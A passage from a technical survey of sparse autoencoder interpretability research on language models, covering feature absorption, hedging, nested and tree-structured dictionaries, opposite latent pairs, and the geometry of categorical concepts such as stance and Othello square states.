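Chanin and colleagues tested a real model, Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. They prompted the model with a few example words, each followed by its first letter, and then a new word, and recorded the activation at the new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and chose the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. Usually one or two latents stood out clearly.

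No SAE classified first letters as well as the probes did. Latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the opposite in those with a high L0. The average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half, but the best L0 varied by letter, with rare letters such as Z doing best at the lowest L0.

Low recall can mean that a letter has several latents, each covering some of its cases. To detect this, Chanin and colleagues used *k-sparse probing*, which trains a classifier on only the k most useful latents. They increased k from 1 to 15 and counted a split whenever one more latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. In an SAE for the model's first layer, the F1 for L rose by about 0.08 when k went from 1 to 2 and by less than 0.01 at each later step, while the F1 for N hardly changed. For L, one of the two latents fired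 on tokens that start with a lowercase l and the other on tokens that start with a capital L. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs. A split like the one for L does little harm, since an analyst can find both latents and see what they have in common.

Absorption is harder to notice. In one layer-3 SAE, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" detector and has an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can output its first letter. Latent 1085 fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT" instead.

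The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Chanin and colleagues switched off each latent in turn and measured the change in the gap between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other 25. Switching off latent 1085 reduced the gap by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe component of latent 1085's direction and repeated the test, so the model was using that component to name the letter.

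The *absorption rate* counts cases like this one:

1. For each letter, find its main latent, or all of its latents if k-sparse probing detects a split.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate how much switching off each active latent would change the model's answer. (They used integrated gradients, a cheaper approximation to switching latents off one by one.)
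4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 tokens that start with S, the main latent misses 150 of them, and 60 of those pass step 4. The absorption rate is then 6%, although the main latent misses 15% of the tokens. The other 90 misses may also involve absorption, because the measure leaves out cases where several latents share the letter's direction or where the main latent fires weakly. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and regard the rate as a conservative estimate. The measure works only up to layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter information to the position where it gives its answer.

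"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others trained for the study on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The absorption rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs, varied greatly between letters, and had no clear trend across layers. The paper concludes that changing an SAE's size or sparsity is not enough to remove absorption.

They also tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. This worked best in layers 7–9, and it worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000. Even in the best SAEs, it succeeded completely on some words and had no effect on others, as one would expect if some words have their own latents that encode the letter.

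Absorption is especially likely with first letters because the token alone determines the letter, so thousands of features, many of them for common words, are perfectly nested within the letter categories. The state of an Othello square depends on the whole sequence of moves, and no single frequent feature implies it in the same way. The experiments show that the latent for a value can fail to fire on cases covered by its subcategories, but the rates don't carry over to variables with few or rare subcategories.

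### Searching for absorption without labels

Measuring the absorption rate requires a probe trained on labels, so it can only find gaps in concepts the analyst already has in mind. An automatic search could instead use the latents' downstream effects. The "short" latent and the "starts with S" latent never fire together, but they should have similar effects because both add the S direction. The latents for "starts with S" and "starts with T" also never fire together, but they push the model towards different answers.

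Such a search needs two SAEs, one at an earlier layer and one at a slightly later layer. Researchers would switch off one latent in the first SAE, record the change in every latent of the second, and repeat this for other latents. They would then look for pairs of latents in the first SAE that never fire together but cause similar changes in the second. If the later SAE has separate latents for "short" and "starts with S", switching off the earlier "short" latent should affect both, while switching off the earlier "starts with S" latent should affect only the later "starts with S" latent. This asymmetry would also identify the more specific latent.

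The method fails if the later SAE has absorbed the same feature. The later "short" latent then responds to the earlier "short" latent, the later "starts with S" latent responds to the earlier "starts with S" latent, and the two sets of effects no longer overlap. In a trial on Gemma 2 2B, the distribution of similarity scores had one peak instead of two, and pairs that looked like absorption had scores at both ends of the range. Some pairs that never fired together in about a million prompts did fire together on prompts written to make them do so.

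The distinction is also less clear in principle than the letter examples make it seem. "Los" and "Angeles" are different tokens, so their latents never fire together, but both make Californian topics more likely. "March" and "April" are values of one variable, and both make a day of the month more likely as the next token. So latents can have similar effects because they share a parent feature, even if no latent has a gap.

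### Nested dictionaries as a repair

Bussmann and colleagues argue that these faults come from the training objective and that a simple change to it can largely remove them. Their *Matryoshka SAE*, named after Russian nesting dolls, orders its latents and trains several dictionaries at once. The smallest uses only the first m₁ latents, the next uses the first m₂, and so on up to the full set. If x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ latents, the loss contains

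‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

The first latents have to reconstruct the activation as well as possible without the later ones, so they tend to represent common, general features.

In the earlier example, suppose the smallest dictionary includes "dog" but not "labrador". If "dog" fires on a labrador, the smallest dictionary misses only the labrador direction, for a squared error of 1. If "dog" does not fire, it misses both directions and the error is 2. With an L1 weight of 0.1, absorption would reduce the penalty by only about 0.06 on that input, so it no longer lowers the total loss. But this depends on the order of the latents. If "dog" and "labrador" first enter in the same dictionary, each nested dictionary contains both or neither, and absorption lowers the loss as it did before.

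Bussmann and colleagues first tried this on a toy model with 20 dimensions. Its features formed a tree in which a child could occur only when its parent did, and some children of the same parent were mutually exclusive. In an ordinary SAE, the parent latents did not fire when one of their children was active. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent latents fired regardless of which child was present, and the latents' directions matched the true features with little overlap.

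Month names could form such a family, with "month" as the parent. A Matryoshka SAE would ideally have one latent for "month" and twelve for the individual names. An ordinary SAE would have only the twelve, each with the "month" direction mixed in. The Matryoshka version is not obviously more faithful. Every month token has exactly one name, so the activations are always "month plus March", "month plus April" and so on, which twelve latents can reconstruct as well as thirteen. Only evidence about what later layers use can show whether "month" is a separate feature of the model. Such evidence exists for first letters, where removing the S component from the "short" latent removed the latent's effect on the answer.

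On a small model trained on children's stories, a 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words such as "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both the specific latents and a general one that still fired on those names.

The largest test was on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents in five nested dictionaries, the smallest of which had 2,048. Bussmann and colleagues compared it with a BatchTopK SAE of the same size, both with an L0 of 40:

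| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | baseline | about 50% longer |

The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the activation but had about a tenth of the absorption. As its dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, its scores on most tests improved or held steady, while the scores of other designs often fell. Its latents also had less in common with each other. When Bussmann and colleagues trained a smaller SAE on the decoder directions of a large SAE, the smaller one explained 55% of the variance in those directions for BatchTopK and 42% for Matryoshka.

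Further experiments suggest that the number of nested dictionaries in a Matryoshka SAE controls a trade-off between absorption and reconstruction. With three dictionaries instead of five, reconstruction was better and absorption was worse. With ten, absorption was slightly lower, but the model performed much worse when it ran on the reconstructions, and the latents were harder to interpret. Matryoshka SAEs showed no clear gain on models that play board games, where they scored about the same as other designs at an L0 of up to 150 and somewhat worse above that. The benefit is well established for first letters, but it can't be assumed for variables without an obvious hierarchy.

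### Trees and matching pursuit

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) prevents gaps more directly. It assigns a parent to each latent below the top level and lets the latent fire only if its parent does. A "labrador" latent under "dog" therefore can't fire unless "dog" does. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors level by level, as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, the method periodically moves latents that have stopped firing to parents that need more children. Top-level latents have no parent restriction, so a "labrador" latent at that level could still absorb "dog".

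Cao and colleagues compared several SAE designs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar amounts of splitting and absorption, and both had clearly less than TopK SAEs. The Tree SAE reconstructed activations more accurately than the other two. Its main drawback was that more of its latents never fired, which Cao and colleagues attribute to its rigid structure. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they behaved almost like mutually exclusive values, although the method doesn't require this.

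Cao and colleagues also show why firing patterns alone are poor evidence of a hierarchy. A latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active on every token where a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. By the usual test, party names would be a subcategory of time. They therefore also require both latents' decoder directions to align with a probe for the child concept, and the party latent fails this test.

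Matching pursuit changes the encoder instead. In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), the encoder picks the dictionary direction that best matches the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder up to a fixed number of times. After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just used and, in practice, nearly perpendicular to all earlier ones. This should help separate broad features from the finer ones that refine them, and the method recovered the structure of a synthetic tree.

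On GPT-2 small, it gave the most accurate reconstructions in the comparison by Cao and colleagues, but it had significantly more splitting and absorption than even the TopK SAE. The labrador example suggests why. If the dictionary contains "dog", "labrador" and the merged direction, the merged direction scores 1.41 on a labrador's activation, while the other two score 1 each. The encoder picks the merged direction first, which leaves nothing to reconstruct. Greedy selection therefore favours merged directions, and the perpendicular steps don't prevent this.

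### Absorption in dictionaries from 2026

Researchers still treat absorption as an open problem. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) calls it a key problem and tries to reduce it by disrupting co-occurrence patterns in the training text. This fits the explanation above, because leaving a parent latent inactive can only save activity if its child reliably accompanies it. The method consistently reduced absorption on Pythia-160M (a small open model) and Gemma 2 2B and improved several other scores.

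Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for nearly the opposite effect, in which one latent for the parent replaces the latents for its children. Suppose each child in a family contributes a shared direction of length 1 plus its own perpendicular direction of length α, and k children are active at once. If each active latent costs λ, coding every child exactly costs λk. A single parent latent costs λ plus a squared error of α²k, because it misses the children's own directions. The parent is cheaper when

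λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 1, the threshold is 2 for two active children and 1.33 for four. With only one active child there is no threshold, because the parent latent incurs the same sparsity penalty as the child's latent and leaves an error. Only one exclusive value is active at a time (k = 1), so this collapse never lowers the loss for a single categorical variable as long as the dictionary has room for all its values. The formula therefore applies to families such as fruits, several of which can be present together.

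In all 30 simulated settings, the formula predicted the change from child latents to a parent latent to within 15%. Zhang and colleagues then looked for the predicted effects in TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, using families of related nouns from the WordNet dictionary. They measured how much better the SAE's directions matched a family as a whole than its individual members. On families they had not used to develop the measure, the results followed the predicted order, with correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11 after controlling for family size. Random groups of nouns did not show this pattern. Because the researchers switched to this measure after family size dominated their preregistered one, the test on new families is the more important evidence. Adding parent directions to the model's activations raised its score for the parent category by the same median amount as adding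 child directions. The experiment therefore shows that the family's directions affect the model, but it can't show that the model has a separate parent feature.

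## Anticorrelated values: mixed latents, opposite pairs and stance

Absorption requires one feature to occur only when another does. The values of a single variable, by contrast, seldom or never occur together. This anticorrelation affects where a model stores the values and which latents an SAE learns for them.

### Where networks place exclusive features

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), small networks had to represent four features, in two sets of two, in two dimensions. The networks gave the features in a set perpendicular directions if they always occurred together and opposite directions if they never did. Exclusive features can share a line because they never occur together, so they don't cancel each other out.

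Whether a network represents features as opposite directions can depend on how many dimensions it has. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained similar networks on 12 synthetic features whose correlations form a ring. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With 6 to 10, it used opposite pairs (6 dimensions are just enough for six pairs), and with 12, it gave each feature its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

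In an experiment on real text, each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. The networks again arranged the twelve month names in a circle, because "January" appears in the same passage as "February" or "December" more often than "August". Overlap between the directions of words that often appear together can help reconstruction. When "December" is present, for example, its overlap with "Christmas" contributes to reconstructing "Christmas". In wider networks, the month directions became nearly perpendicular, while Roman numerals still formed an ordered shape.

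A passage in this experiment can mention several months, so the months are not exclusive values. A token names only one month, but a language model's activation at that token also carries information about the surrounding passage. A circle of months may therefore reflect which months appear together, rather than the limit of one month per token.

Prieto and colleagues also found ordered shapes that correlations can't explain. They trained a network to give the compass direction from one US city to another, and no pair of cities occurred twice in the data. The network still stored the cities' coordinates. Its accuracy was 93% when only the coordinate directions remained and 22% when they were removed. An analyst therefore can't tell from geometry alone whether a set of directions represents exclusive values, words that share contexts, or quantities the model computes with.

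### SAEs that learn combinations

A simple experiment tested whether SAEs can recover four features that form two mutually exclusive pairs. Every input contained exactly one of x₁ and x₂, and exactly one of y₁ and y₂. A small network stored the features in two dimensions and, as expected, placed x₁ opposite x₂ and y₁ opposite y₂. Researchers then trained SAEs on the network's activations.

The SAEs mostly learned latents for combinations such as "x₂ and y₁" rather than for the true features. These latents point along the diagonals between the true directions. In the first version of the data, the x and the y in an input always had equal strength, and only one of five SAEs trained with the same settings found even a single true feature. In the second version, the two strengths varied independently, and the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly. Some training settings produced the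 true features, but other runs with the same settings learned combinations and reached a lower loss. Penalizing similarity between the latents' directions didn't help.

Critics objected that this result was not an error by the SAEs. The four features span only two dimensions, so x₁ and x₂ are the two ends of one axis, and y₁ and y₂ are the two ends of another. The same plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, and the SAE is given no information about which pair the experimenter intended.

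This objection is correct for the first version of the data. Since x and y are always equally strong, every activation lies on a diagonal. Four features along the diagonals, one active at a time, would produce exactly the same data and be the simpler explanation.

In the second version, the activations fill a square evenly, and its sides are parallel to the true axes, so a method that looks for statistically independent components could find those axes. The L1 penalty still slightly favours the diagonals, which are the wrong directions. If the strengths are s and t, the penalty is s + t for latents along the true axes and 1.41 times the larger strength for latents along the diagonals. When the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the penalty averages 1 for the true axes and 0.94 for the diagonals.

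The third version comes closest to answering the critics. Only one feature was present in 75% of inputs, so those activations lay exactly on the true axes. More of the best SAEs now found the true features, but success was still unreliable and followed no clear trend in the training settings. The same calculation as before gives an average penalty of 0.63 for the true directions and 0.77 for the diagonals. The true directions have the lower penalty once more than about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. If the SAE can reconstruct the data well, the objective therefore favours the true directions here, so at least some of the failures probably come from training that got stuck. This may be less common in larger dictionaries, since two dimensions leave training few ways around a poor solution.

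### Feature hedging

The sparsity penalty caused the combinations above, but reconstruction error can also mix features if the dictionary is too small to give each one a latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies the smallest case, an SAE with one latent and data with two features. The features f₁ and f₂ had perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions and had strength 1 whenever they fired. The ideal latent would represent f₁ and ignore f₂.

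Some arithmetic shows why it doesn't. Suppose the latent fires exactly when f₁ is on. The SAE can then produce one output for inputs with f₁ and another for inputs without it. To minimise squared error, each output should equal the average activation of its group. The latent's direction is the difference between the two averages:

f₁ + (rate of f₂ when f₁ is on − rate of f₂ when f₁ is off) × f₂

If the two rates differ, the best latent contains some f₂. The SAE has no way to represent f₂ exactly, so it uses f₁ as a clue to how likely f₂ is. Chanin and colleagues call this *feature hedging*. Their four experiments agree well with the formula:

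| Relation between f₁ and f₂ | Rate of f₂ when f₁ is on | Rate of f₂ when f₁ is off | Predicted share of f₂ | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | f₁ alone |
| f₂ occurs only with f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | f₁ plus about a quarter as much f₂ |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | some f₂ under a weak L1 penalty, none under a strong one |
| Anticorrelated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | a negative amount of f₂ |

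In the independent case, f₂ went into the decoder's bias instead, at a strength of 0.2, its average.

A stronger L1 penalty can remove a positive share of f₂, because a latent with a positive share also fires when f₂ occurs alone, which increases the penalty. It can't remove a negative share, because f₂ occurring alone pushes the latent's input below zero and the ReLU sets the latent to zero. It also can't remove a positive share in the second row, where f₂ never occurs alone. In the anticorrelated case, hedging reduces the squared error by only about 1%, but no term in the loss penalizes it. When the SAE had two latents, it learned both anticorrelated features correctly.

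For exclusive values, f₂ is never on when f₁ is, so the negative share can be large. For example, the Othello square is empty 60% of the time, mine 20% and yours 20%. If a dictionary has a latent for "empty" but none for the other two values, the formula gives that latent the direction "empty" minus half of "mine" minus half of "yours". This direction contrasts empty with occupied, which is a sensible way to describe the square with one latent. It is mixed only if one expects the latent to match a feature for "empty" alone. Rare values such as month names are almost uncorrelated, so hedging between them is negligible.

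Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by training an SAE, adding 64 latents and continuing training. For comparison, they also continued training a copy without the added latents on the same text. If an old latent had been compensating for a feature that had no latent of its own, its direction should shift once that feature gets one. Their score is the size of the shift along the new latents' directions, minus the shift along random directions.

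On Gemma 2 2B, the score was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than for wider ones, but was still above zero at 65,536 latents. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than SAEs with an L1 penalty, perhaps because the penalty suppresses positive shares. The score doesn't separate positive from negative shares, so it can't show how much of the hedging involves exclusive values.

Hedging also complicates the use of Matryoshka SAEs to reduce absorption. The smallest nested dictionary has to reconstruct activations with few latents, so it hedges more than an ordinary SAE of the full width. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance between hedging and absorption by changing the weight of each nested dictionary in the loss, but some of both remained.

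### Too few active latents

A dictionary can have enough latents and still mix features if too few can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built data with five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so that two were active on average. Four of the features were anticorrelated with the fifth. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 (average number of active latents) of 2 recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, an SAE that started at the correct dictionary moved away from it during training. The latents for the four features each gained a negative component of the fifth feature's direction, but did not mix with one another.

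The cause resembles ordinary hedging. If the SAE can't activate every latent needed, the active latents have to compensate for what the inactive ones would have added. A latent that fires when the fifth feature is unlikely can do this by subtracting some of that feature.

Mixing lowers reconstruction error, so the error doesn't reveal the problem. In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73 at an L0 of 5, while the true dictionary had an error of 4.88 when restricted to the same L0. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction against L0, and on such a plot the correct dictionary would look worse than the trained SAE. Setting L0 too low affected every latent, while setting it too high also led to mixing but left many latents correct.

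The right L0 is hard to find when the true features are unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reasoned that a clean latent should have almost no overlap with activations that lack its feature, and they used this idea to score the whole dictionary. In the 50-feature test, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. On a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks, probes that used only a few latents also performed best near an L0 of 200.

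Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, and Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at an L0 of 40. If 200 is about right, all of these are too sparse. But that estimate is an average over all latents, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that the same L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. The first-letter latents described earlier had their best F1 at an L0 of 25–100, so different variables may need different L0s. A low L0 is likely to be especially harmful to always-on variables, since each may need an active latent on every input.

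### Two latents for one line

Even an SAE with enough latents and the right L0 has to split a two-sided variable into two opposite latents, because its latent activations can't be negative.

Dorrell proves that adding latents beyond two never lowers the loss, even if a few points lie far out on the line, because one latent can reach every point on its side of the bias by firing at different strengths. The dictionary needs the pair only when neither end of the line holds more than half of the data, the threshold given earlier. With a small L1 weight, the bias then sits at the median, so neither latent can fire on more than half of inputs.

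Opposite pairs are common in real SAEs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in Gemma 2 2B. It gave each latent a score that approaches 1 if another latent has nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in GPT-2 and in SAEs of a different design.

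The pairs seem to reflect the structure of the model's activations rather than accidents of training. Sun and colleagues removed the subspace of the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of sparser latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The model therefore has directions that are active on a large share of tokens, and SAEs represent many of them with opposite pairs.

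Only some of these directions have a meaning a person can name. One pair tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token and others track the token's position, both of which are quantities rather than categories. Another group, in the middle layers, changes meaning with the text. In one passage, latent 7541 fired on facts about a casino, while its opposite, latent 2009, fired on the search for a buyer. In another passage, the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference.

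To test opposite pairs of latents, Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent or the other and asked a language model to judge which side of the pair the continuation resembled. For one pair, the judge found about 4% of cases unclear when it saw examples from the same passage, and 71% when the examples came from other passages. This pair may switch between whatever two topics a passage contains, though it could also have a fixed meaning too abstract to name. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents.

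An SAE can also fail to learn the second latent of a pair. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examines a toy model in which features 1 and 8 have almost exactly opposite directions. The SAE learned one latent on their shared line, and it fired on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8. But a common test of recovery ignores the sign of the cosine, and by that test the latent matched both features almost perfectly. Across two SAEs, all five "recovered" features that turned out to have no effect were cases of this kind. The paper describes this as faithful compression of the model's geometry. The latent does capture the shared line, but it contributes nothing when feature 8 is present, so an analyst who relies on it would miss one of the two values.

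### Latents with a sign

If non-negativity causes the split, removing that constraint should let one latent cover the whole line. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, keep the k latents with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative. On pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", one of their latents was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Across four language models, their SAEs usually reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs at the same sparsity. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that AbsTopK improved reconstruction by 30–40% on synthetic data but did worse than TopK on the activations of both trained models. The paper suggests that differences in training could explain the disagreement with the earlier results.

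In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) tested a different signed design at three places in each of two models. If a fraction p of features come in perfectly opposite pairs, signed latents should shrink the dictionary to 1 − p/2 of its original size. In practice, 16,384 signed latents reconstructed activations about as well as 32,768 ordinary ones, with far fewer latents that never fired. The share of signed latents that made real use of both signs ranged from 4% to 77%, depending on the place and the dictionary size.

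In a blinded audit, judges could rarely name any opposition between the two sides of a latent, so these latents are not good evidence that language models have many two-sided concepts. One latent, for example, was positive for the education group Parent Revolution and negative for media owned by Rupert Murdoch. Judges found oppositions no more often in nearly opposite pairs of ordinary latents. This is probably because any two features that seldom occur together can share a line with little interference, even if they are not alternatives to each other. Exclusive values meet this condition, but so do most pairs of rare, unrelated features.

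Wieciech and colleagues found that intervening on a single signed latent could push the model's behaviour in either direction, while intervening on a pair of "opposite" ordinary latents could not. A signed latent can therefore work well for steering even if its positive and negative directions have no common subject.

### For, against and neutral

Stance is a natural test of the theory because a text's position on a proposal looks like a categorical variable with the values "for", "against" and "neutral". Most tokens express no stance on any given proposal, so the theory suggests that "no stance" should be the default and have no latent, while "for" and "against" should each have one. If the model stores these two at opposite ends of a line, their latents would form an opposite pair that fires rarely, unlike the dense pairs in Gemma. "Neutral" would need a latent only if the model distinguishes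 a balanced discussion of the proposal from text about something else.

A dictionary could represent stances on ten topics with 12 latents, one for each topic plus a shared "for" and a shared "against". A one-sided text would then activate two of them. Or it could use 20 latents, such as "for a carbon tax" and "against a carbon tax", and the same text would activate only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second option if the dictionary has room for 20 latents. An analyst would then find many narrow latents and no general one for support or opposition.

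The evidence on which of these happens is thin. None of the SAE experiments described so far sorted natural texts into for, against and neutral and checked which latents fired. The nearest results concern other variables:

| Variable | What SAE studies report | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | One signed latent covers both (Zhu and colleagues) | Whether opinions behave like single words |
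| Positive or negative sentiment | Zhu and colleagues give it as an example of a two-sided concept | Whether one latent covers both sides |
| Agreement with the user | Earlier SAEs had latents for sycophantic phrasing, according to Zhu and colleagues | Whether disagreement has a latent, or an opposite direction |
| Refusal or compliance | Steering with SAE latents makes models much safer on harmful requests | Whether compliance has its own latent |
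| For, against or neutral | No direct test | Whether latents are separate, signed or tied to topics |

Refusal has the most evidence. Zhu and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B with signed latents and raised its safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 17 to 81. Ordinary TopK latents raised it to 78. Steering towards refusal requires only one side of the variable, so ordinary latents have little disadvantage. The small gap between the scores therefore doesn't show whether refusal and compliance lie on the same line.

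Zhu and colleagues also compare their method with a direction computed from labelled examples, by subtracting the average activation of one group from that of the other. This worked about as well, with a score of 81. Arditi and colleagues (2024) likewise report that a single direction mediates refusal. But subtracting two averages always produces one direction, even if the model stores the two groups in separate, perpendicular directions. The success of such a direction therefore shows that the contrast affects the model's behaviour, but not that a dictionary should represent it with one signed latent.

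The dense pairs in Gemma suggest that directions that separate whatever two subjects a passage contains might also separate the two sides of a debate. A latent could then seem to represent "against" in an article about taxes but represent something unrelated elsewhere. Sun and colleagues didn't test this, but their results are a good reason not to label a stance latent from examples on only one topic.

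A direct test would need three texts on each proposal, one arguing for it, one arguing against it and one describing it neutrally, all with similar vocabulary. Researchers could select latents on some topics and measure their precision and recall on others. General "for" and "against" latents would keep similar precision and recall on new topics, while topic-bound ones would lose most of their recall. The neutral texts would show whether neutrality has its own latent or is just the absence of the other two. Steering along each latent in both directions would show whether pushing the model away from "for" produces opposition or only removes support.

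## The view that a categorical variable needs a block of directions

An SAE that represents "for" and "against" with separate latents contains nothing that links the two. Its user has to infer from firing patterns that they are alternatives, and those patterns are weak evidence. Researchers who favour blocks want the dictionary to recover the variable itself, with its values as positions inside it. For Othello, the dictionary would have one element per square, whose coordinates give the square's state.

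The modest version of this view is that grouping a categorical variable's values makes a dictionary easier to use. A stronger version is that single directions can't represent the variable without breaking it into fragments. Whether this is true depends on where the activations lie. If they sit at K fixed points, K latents can cover them, but if they fill the space between those points, many more latents may be useful.

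### Categories as simplices

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, start from how a language model chooses its next word. The model turns the text so far into a vector l, and every word y in its vocabulary has a vector g(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(l · g(y)). A vector v represents "animal" if its dot product with g(y) is the same positive number for every animal word and zero for every other word. Adding v to l makes animal words more likely as a group without changing their probabilities relative to one another.

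A category such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} becomes the shape whose corners are its values' vectors. According to the group's poster, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, this shape is a simplex if the model can give the values any set of probabilities. For exclusive values, the simplex also follows from the definition of v. If the "fish" vector were a weighted sum of the other three, its product with "trout" would be zero, because each of theirs is, and this would contradict its definition. The four vectors are therefore independent, and their end points form a tetrahedron.

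Park and colleagues took 957 concepts from the WordNet dictionary and estimated a vector for each in Google's Gemma model. In slides on the same work, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) compare the products with their predicted size and plot the words of several categories around the corners of their polytopes. They also report that the "animal" vector is perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", and that cosines between concept vectors follow distances in WordNet.

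The simplices are weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that nonsense categories made of random words also form them, and that even untrained word vectors show the same geometry. This is unsurprising, because any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, which is unlikely in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Park and colleagues replied to an earlier critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. They granted that shuffled word lists also yield perpendicular vectors when the child's list is part of the parent's, so they repeated the test with separate lists. They defended the result on hierarchies, not the one on simplices.

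The hierarchical pattern may also have a simpler source in how often words appear near each other. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found it in word2vec, which computes word vectors from these co-occurrences. Words that are closer in WordNet appear together more often, and this alone is enough to separate animals from plants first and birds from fish later. The pattern therefore doesn't show that a model treats a category as one unit.

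Park and colleagues' framework also gives each value a vector, so it is equally consistent with a dictionary that has one latent per value. Support for blocks would require evidence that something is lost when these vectors become separate dictionary elements.

### A one-hot variable under a formal definition

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a feature with several coordinates is more than a collection of simpler ones. They consider only inputs on which the feature is active. The feature is *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that satisfy at least one of these conditions:

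- **Separable:** p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), so that knowing one part gives no information about the other.
- **Mixture:** p(a, b) = w·p(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)·q(a, b), where δ(b) means that b is exactly zero. A share w of the inputs varies only along a, and the remaining inputs lie elsewhere.

Latitude and longitude are their example of a separable feature. To test a one-hot variable, take an Othello square whose states form a triangle with sides of length 1. Let a run along the side between "mine" and "yours", and let b measure the distance from that side:

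| State | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | −0.5 | 0 |
| Yours | 0.5 | 0 |
| Empty | 0 | 0.87 |

At least one of the two coordinates is always zero, so the square is a mixture and therefore reducible. Engels and colleagues' own example of a mixture is a one-hot code on a simplex, and they suggest dog breed as a case in natural language.

Engels and colleagues propose that activations are sums of many low-dimensional *irreducible* features. A purely one-hot variable isn't irreducible, which removes the strongest argument for blocks where values are clear-cut. But the reduction in the table gives two directions, one contrasting "mine" with "yours" and one for "empty", rather than three latents. Separating out "mine" or "yours" instead of "empty" works equally well. With K values, separating out one value at a time gives K − 1 directions. Single directions are enough under the definition, but it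 doesn't determine which set to use.

Real data never fit these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues also measure how close a feature comes. Their mixture index is the largest share of inputs that fits into a thin band:

M = max over v and c of P( |v · f + c| < ε√E[(v · f + c)²] )

Here f is the feature's position, v and c set the direction and place of the band, and ε is the band's relative width, set to 0.1. A lower M means the feature is harder to reduce. For three equally likely states, a band along one side of the triangle holds two corners, so M is 0.67. If the square is empty 60% of the time, mine 20% and yours 20%, M is 0.80. The weekday circle in GPT-2 scored 0.475.

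### When the model is unsure

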